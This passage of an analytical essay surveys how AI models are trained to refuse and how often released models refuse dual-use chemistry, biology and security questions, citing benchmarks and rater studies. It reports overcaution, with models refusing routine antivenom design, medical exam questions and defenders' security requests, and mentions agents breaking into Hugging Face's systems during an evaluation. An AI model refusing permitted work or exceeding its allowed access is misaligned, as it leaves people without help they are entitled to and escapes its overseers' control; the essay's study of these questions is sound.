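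| Refusal suggesting the software's maker | 0.4 | 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.40 | 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.40 |
| General explanation in technical language | 0.6 | 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.60 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |
| The real fault, in four plain sentences | 1.0 | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 | 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.90 |

The assistant learns to give the general explanation if the safety score is sound. If the score is based on appearance, it learns to reveal the fault when it can find it and to refuse politely when it can't. A developer who uses safe-completions still needs a person or model that can tell the last two replies apart. Yuan and colleagues explain what the safety score should measure but don't identify any raters behind it.

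### The controlled comparison

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completions. Both versions had the same architecture, the same other training data and the same amount of safety training. The researchers also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, but those models differ in many other ways, so the matched pair is better evidence about the method.

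The researchers drew about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, generated four replies to each, and had a language model grade them. The safe-completion version was safer than the refusal version on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on benign and malicious ones. Among replies graded safe, those from the safe-completion version scored slightly higher for helpfulness on benign and dual-use prompts, and more than a point higher on malicious ones, on a scale of 1 to 4.

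Part of that large gain comes from the scale. A hard refusal gets 1, the lowest mark, and a refusal with some safety advice gets at least 2, so adding safety advice to hard refusals raises the score without giving the user any of what they asked for. The safe-completion version was slightly less safe on malicious requests about wrongdoing, though Yuan and colleagues argue that its extra failures were probably mild. A separate grader that had not seen the policy rated the safe-completion version's unsafe replies as less harmful overall than the other version's.

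The biology case study used 620 prompts where a fully detailed answer could be highly useful for causing harm, along with some that only looked dangerous. The matched models were equally safe, and the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. Biologists with legitimate questions would benefit if the extra help reached them, but an average over the whole set doesn't show how much of the gain came from the harmless prompts.

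GPT-5 Thinking was safer and more helpful than o3 on these prompts. The grader rated the harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of its unsafe replies, against 42.7% of o3's. A language model made all of these judgements, and the paper doesn't report that biologists checked the biology scores. Grading by a model can be good enough to compare two versions, but it can't catch a dangerous answer that neither the grader nor the assistant recognises as dangerous.

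### Reviewers without the policy

Yuan and colleagues checked their results with human reviewers. For each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five reviewers compared the two matched models' replies without knowing which model wrote which. They rated each reply's safety from 0 to 3, then chose the more helpful reply, and then the one that better balanced help against harm. Reviewers also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking in the same way.

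| Comparison | Replies rated safe | Chosen as more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pair: safe-completions | 0.90 | 53% |
| Matched pair: refusal training | 0.87 | 30% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.90 | 56% |
| o3 | 0.85 | 32% |

The remaining helpfulness judgements were ties. On the safety scale, the matched models averaged 2.57 and 2.51, a small difference, but statistically significant because there were so many ratings. The safe-completion version was rated plainly unsafe a third less often, and reviewers were much more likely to prefer it when they weighed safety and helpfulness together.

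OpenAI recruited the reviewers for their record on knowledge-worker tasks, so most of them are generalist raters in this subject. It withheld its safety policy from them so that their ratings would reflect how the public perceives safety. The 0.90 and 0.87 are good evidence that ordinary readers find the newer replies at least as safe. They are weak evidence about uplift, which readers without training can't judge well. A reply that is cautiously worded and suggests consulting a professional looks safer whatever else it contains.

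The paper reports no comparison with experts. Ratings of a few hundred of the same replies by specialists in biology, chemistry and security would have shown whether generalists' preference for safe-completions matches a specialist's view of what the replies reveal. The 620 biology prompts would have been the natural place to start.

### No side-by-side training experiment

No published experiment seems to have trained one assistant on generalists' labels and another on experts' labels for the same answers. The 31% in the invented case, like the preferences behind it, is therefore not based on measurement. Refusal rates of released models can't show the difference either, because developers don't publish whose labels they used.

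The closest comparison of human raters is much smaller. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of how language models can refuse with psychological care, a doctoral student in psychology and a student assistant in business informatics rated the same model responses. The study used the ratings to choose an automated judge, and both raters' labels led to the same choice. This is mildly encouraging for generalists, but there were only two raters, and choosing a judge is an easier test than training an assistant.

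Mu and colleagues studied the mechanism more directly, but with models as graders instead of people. They used graders of four sizes to apply the same rules during training. The smallest judged the rules' yes-or-no statements correctly 44% of the time, and the largest 94%. As grader accuracy improved, the trained assistant refused fewer harmless prompts and stayed about as safe. With weak graders, training mainly encouraged refusal.

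This matches what happens in the invented case when labellers can't tell harmless prompts from harmful ones. But the small graders were poor at reading in general, whereas a generalist rater reads well and lacks one kind of knowledge. The rules also covered subjects such as hate speech, which a careful reader can judge with little training.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to design. Generalists and experts would label the same pairs of answers in chemistry, biology and cybersecurity, including harmless answers in technical language and dangerous ones in plain words. Researchers would fit a reward model to each set of labels and use each to train an otherwise identical assistant. A separate panel of experts would then judge what dangerous information each assistant gave and what harmless information it withheld. Even without training the assistants, researchers could compare how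 each reward model scores refusals and answers. If the generalists' model scored refusals higher than answers on harmless questions and the experts' model scored them lower, the rest of the mechanism would need little further proof.

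## Refusals of chemistry, biology and security questions in released models

Outsiders can see what a released assistant refuses, though not whose labels trained it. To learn whether its refusals depend on the topic or on the uplift an answer would give, a tester needs both harmless questions full of alarming words and hazardous questions, ideally in plain words. An assistant that refuses by topic will turn down many of the harmless questions. The tester can't tell which standard it follows from a single refusal rate for both kinds together.

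### Chemistry

An early test, *Forbidden Science* (Noever and McKee, 2025), had this weakness. It put 512 prompts, 86% of which concerned controlled substances, to four models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73%, Grok-2 20%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 10%, and an open model from Mistral none. Some prompts asked what a drug does and others how to make it more potent, but the paper gives one refusal rate per model for all of them, so Claude's 73% could reflect sound judgement or a blanket refusal to discuss the subject. Noever and McKee also compared the models' answers to three of the prompts with public sources, and found that a US government chemical database gave fuller answers.

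The questions in DualChem, which Scale AI released in October 2026, are closer to those working chemists ask. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote the 600 questions and PhD-level reviewers checked them. DualChem is the first benchmark from a research agreement with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and government specialists advised on its scope and categories. The questions cover molecular design, synthesis, purification, validation and information management. Each could come from an honest researcher or someone planning harm.

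Scale tested more than 30 models, which answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average and about 67% at best. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without a model and about 48% with one, an uplift ratio of 1.5. The announcement doesn't give the number of participants or specify what else they could consult. With a model's help, they did no better than the average model alone, much like the biology novices in Zhang and colleagues' study.

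The models often identified a question as dual-use and then gave a substantive answer anyway. Scale found only a weak link between recognizing a risk and refusing, and treats this as a gap in the safeguards, but it isn't necessarily one. A chemist may notice that a question about purification could also interest a poisoner and still answer it, because the answer is in standard laboratory manuals. Models that refused whenever they noticed a dual use would be refusing questions based on their topic.

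The severity results are more worrying. Scale had models score how dual-use various scenarios were, using examples that experts had labelled benign or harmful. The models' scores matched the experts' only weakly and varied widely between cases. In SciHazard, models graded severity much as experts did, but they could use a written grid and official control lists. Such lists are little help with DualChem's questions, which concern ordinary laboratory work. The announcement gives no refusal rates or agreement coefficients, so the weak agreement it reports can't be compared with figures from other fields.

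*onepot-Bench 0* (2026) describes SynthRefusal, a smaller chemistry test of whether a model responds to a molecule's name or to the substance itself. It consists of synthesis requests that identify molecules in different ways, including by a text code for their structure, and it records how the responses vary. It has a separate category for replies that refuse only after disclosing relevant chemistry, which a plain refusal rate would count as successes.

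### Biology

Biologists have published much fuller figures. For *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), 14 specialists wrote two sets of tasks for AI agents. The 61 routine tasks come from published research and often contain alarming words. One asks for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as a researcher developing an antivenom might. The 46 red-team tasks read like ordinary laboratory work, but their attached data contain a hidden hazard.

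Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ran from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on tasks with concealed hazards. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often. The two rates had a correlation of 0.91, so the systems that caught more hazards did so mostly by refusing more tasks of both kinds. Low refusal rates on the tasks with concealed hazards partly reflect a lack of skill, because a model has to analyse the data to find the hazard. When the researchers told agents to judge whether a task was acceptable instead of doing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok caught somewhat more hazards (14.5% to 19.6%, against 13%), but provider filters had blocked so many runs that few were left to compare.

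Two other tests from the spring of 2026 cover many of the same models. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) has 47 sets of three protein-design requests that differ only in their target, which is an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or either a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly regulated organisms. For *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists with PhDs who worked at or with SecureBio wrote 398 hazardous questions that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 harmless ones that it should always answer. The table gives the share that each model refused.

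| Model | Protein design, human protein | Protein design, most restricted target | Biology questions, harmless | Biology questions, hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 21.3% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 100% | 23.7% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | About 2% or less | 67.2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 2–5% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | About 2% or less | 45.5% |
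| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | About 2% or less | Under 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | About 2% or less | About 10% |

Anthropic's models are among the strictest and Mistral's among the most permissive, as in 2025. But how much a model over-refuses depends heavily on what the tester counts as a harmless request. GPT-5.5 refused more than half of the design requests about human proteins and almost none of the harmless questions. Marshall and colleagues' harmless questions are generally shorter and more conceptual, and SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* calls over-refusal "a minority failure mode". That is probably true for people who ask questions about biology, but not for those who use a model to do computational work in it. Kimi's results are harder to explain. Some of its refusals may be technical failures, because Weidener and colleagues counted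 empty replies as refusals in at least part of their test.

Weidener and colleagues measure how well a model separates the tiers with Youden's J, which is the refusal rate on the most restricted targets minus the rate on human proteins. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787. Opus 4.7 scored 0.234, down from 0.671 for Opus 4.5. The score fell because the newer model refused far more requests about human proteins, while refusals of the most restricted targets were already at 100%.

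Those are clear cases of over-refusal, but a high J doesn't show that a model bases its refusals on uplift, because the tiers depend on the target's regulatory status and all the requests have a legitimate research purpose. One request in the most restricted tier asks for a protein that binds a bacterial toxin, which is much the same task as the antivenom design that Wintermute and colleagues count as routine. Refusing this kind of request therefore counts as a success in one benchmark and a failure in the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a J of only 0.13, yet it refused 96% of 15 separate questions openly about making something more harmful. Judged by uplift, it may have handled the two kinds of request better than its J suggests.

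Refusal rates also varied by task. On human proteins, Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a structure, 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme and all requests to make a protein more stable. Marshall and colleagues found that Anthropic's models were more likely than other companies' models to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones, though conceptual answers usually give less uplift.

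However, their scoring gives no credit for a good partial answer, because a reply that gives only general background or suggests something safer counts as a refusal. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same definition and reports that the developer's model refused 64.6% of the hazardous questions. A model that behaved like GPT-5 in the firework example would score the same as one that simply said no.

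### Security

*CyberDualEval* comes closest to testing refusals against uplift. It sorts requests by stage, and three security experts gave each request for a demonstration of a flaw a score from 1 to 4, based on how far a correct, minimal answer would take an attacker. The paper treats scores of 1 and 2 as safe and 3 and 4 as risky.

*CyberDualEval* then checked the scores by having two open models attempt attacks with and without a working demonstration. For flaws that the experts had scored 3 or 4, the demonstration raised DeepSeek's successes from 29 to 43 out of 51, and those of Xiaomi's MiMo from 32 to 44. The paper reports that the help given jumps between scores of 2 and 3. Expert uplift labels are rarely checked against a measurement in this way, although the attackers were models, not people. The experts agreed only moderately (alpha 0.615), and more than one in six pairs of their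 labels fell on opposite sides of the line between safe and risky.

| Model | Refused, demonstrations scored safe | Refused, demonstrations scored risky |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and three other closed models | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.8% | 12.8% |
| Three open models | Near 0% | Near 0% |

None of these models' refusals followed the experts' scores closely, and Opus 4.8's went in the opposite direction. The five strictest models refused 28% to 62% of all safe requests, which include requests to find and explain a flaw as well as safe demonstrations. GPT-6 Astra refused almost no requests for explanations, but Opus 5.5 refused nearly half. Stating a purpose didn't reliably help. When the prompt mentioned a lab assignment, Opus 5.5 answered fewer safe requests and GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky ones.

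Models have refused requests from people defending computer systems. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Frontier models refused to help with critical parts of the defence, and Hugging Face switched to open models that it ran itself. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analyses 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned competition in which every participant was defending a system. Models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. They refused 30.5% of those containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them.

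In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose judging a request by its technical content instead of its subject or the user's stated intent. Their five criteria include how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users need it. A rater would need security knowledge to apply most of them.

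### Filters, policies and deliberate caution

Most of the refusals in these tests came from filters rather than the assistant itself, so they are weak evidence that raters who judged by topic taught it to refuse whole subjects. In *CyberDualEval*, the provider's filter stopped the request or handed it to another model in 5,586 of the closed models' 5,614 refusals. In Wintermute and colleagues' test, a filter blocked 40% of GPT-5.5's attempts at routine tasks, and the model itself declined 4%.

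The same filter makes a company's refusals look alike. Of 2,223 refusals by Anthropic's models in Weidener and colleagues' test, all but five cited safety policy. Rewording the general instructions at the start of the conversation changed the refusal rates of Anthropic's models by at most 6.7 percentage points and those of other companies' models by 27 to 87 points. Filters can also change quickly. Marshall and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro twice within a few months, and its refusal rate on hazardous questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5%. Almost all the refusals in the second test came from a filter that had produced none in the first. Over the same period, GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3%.

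Filters also need labeled examples, so weak labels may still be part of the cause of these refusals. But a tester can't tell whether the weak labels were used to train the filter or the assistant. A crude filter blocks questions before a well-trained assistant can respond, so from the outside the system looks much the same as an unfiltered assistant that refuses by topic.

Written policy can also produce a pattern of refusals that looks like poor judgement. A system that explained every flaw and refused every demonstration and attack would score 0.733 on *CyberDualEval*'s measure of refusal quality, close to GPT-6 Astra's 0.724. OpenAI may have decided that the public model shouldn't write working code to exploit a flaw, whatever the risk in each case.

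Filters sometimes block more than they are meant to. Anthropic says the biology and chemistry classifier on Claude Fable 5 targets dual-use content that could help malicious actors. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports refusals of standard medical-exam questions and of routine cases of inherited metabolic disease. The researchers can't say whether the classifier or something undocumented was responsible. They also compare their refusal rates with Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions, but the comparison is weak because most sessions presumably have nothing to do with medicine.

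### When broad refusal makes sense

A developer may know that a filter blocks honest users and still want it. Let $H$ be the cost of a harm that the answer would make possible, $C$ the cost of refusing an honest user, and $p$ the chance that the person asking would cause the harm because of the answer. When $p$ is small, refusing is worthwhile if

$$p > \frac{C}{H}$$

If a refusal costs a student $50 worth of time and the possible harm is the theft of a clinic's patient records, at $5 million, the developer should refuse only if more than one asker in 100,000 would carry it out. For an epidemic costing $10 billion, the threshold falls to one in 200 million. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, so a developer who can't tell useful answers from useless ones has good reason to refuse a whole narrow area. The argument is strongest in biology because, as a commenter on *It's time we took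 chem out of chem bio* notes, a pathogen can spread by itself, while the harm from most chemicals is limited by the amount released.

The argument justifies less than it seems to, because $p$ counts only harm that happens because of the answer. For textbook information, $p$ is close to zero however dangerous the subject, so refusing to give it prevents almost no harm. The availability of other models also lowers $p$. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of Marshall and colleagues' 398 hazardous questions, and a determined person can switch to it. Marshall and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were correct, so refusals by stricter models may still have some value as long as those models know more. SecureBio estimates the stricter models' lead over open models at about four months.

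The cost of refusing can also be far more than $50. Patrick Boyle of the company American Wetware, quoted in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, describes his daily experience of using leading models for bioengineering as "one of frustration". Boyle worked on that benchmark, so he isn't neutral, but the refusal rates on routine tasks support him. Weidener and colleagues add that in automated research, a refusal at one step stops the whole chain of work. If that work is on a vaccine, $C$ should also include the cost of the delay.

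Marshall and colleagues would keep refusals that apply to practically everyone but limit them to fewer topics. They would have models refuse 249 of their questions, on matters such as obtaining dangerous pathogens. Even the strictest models fail to refuse some of these. Most of the 52 models they tested answered every question in one theme, which the researchers leave unnamed for safety.

### Fuller answers for vetted professionals

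The other 149 hazardous questions concern research methods with notable potential for misuse. Marshall and colleagues would open these to verified researchers. Companies already run similar programmes. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind-5.5 only to vetted organisations, and Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, to a research preview.

In these programmes, a gatekeeper checks who the reader is, for example by confirming an employer, a laboratory's safety approval or a record of publications. The gatekeeper does not need to know whether a protocol works. This check replaces part of the rater's judgement about what an unknown reader could do with an answer. It also gives honest professionals another way to get answers, so a cautious label on the public model hinders them less.

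Vetting users can lead to different mistakes. A professional with good credentials may misuse the answers or lose control of an account, and the manager of a small clinic or a student at a little-known college may have no credentials to show. Even with vetting, experts have to judge which answers provide enough uplift to restrict, though they can do this once for each category of content instead of for every answer.

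Restricting access to a model also works only while no one else offers the same help without restrictions. *CyberDualEval* notes that soon after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.5, which has comparable cybersecurity skills.
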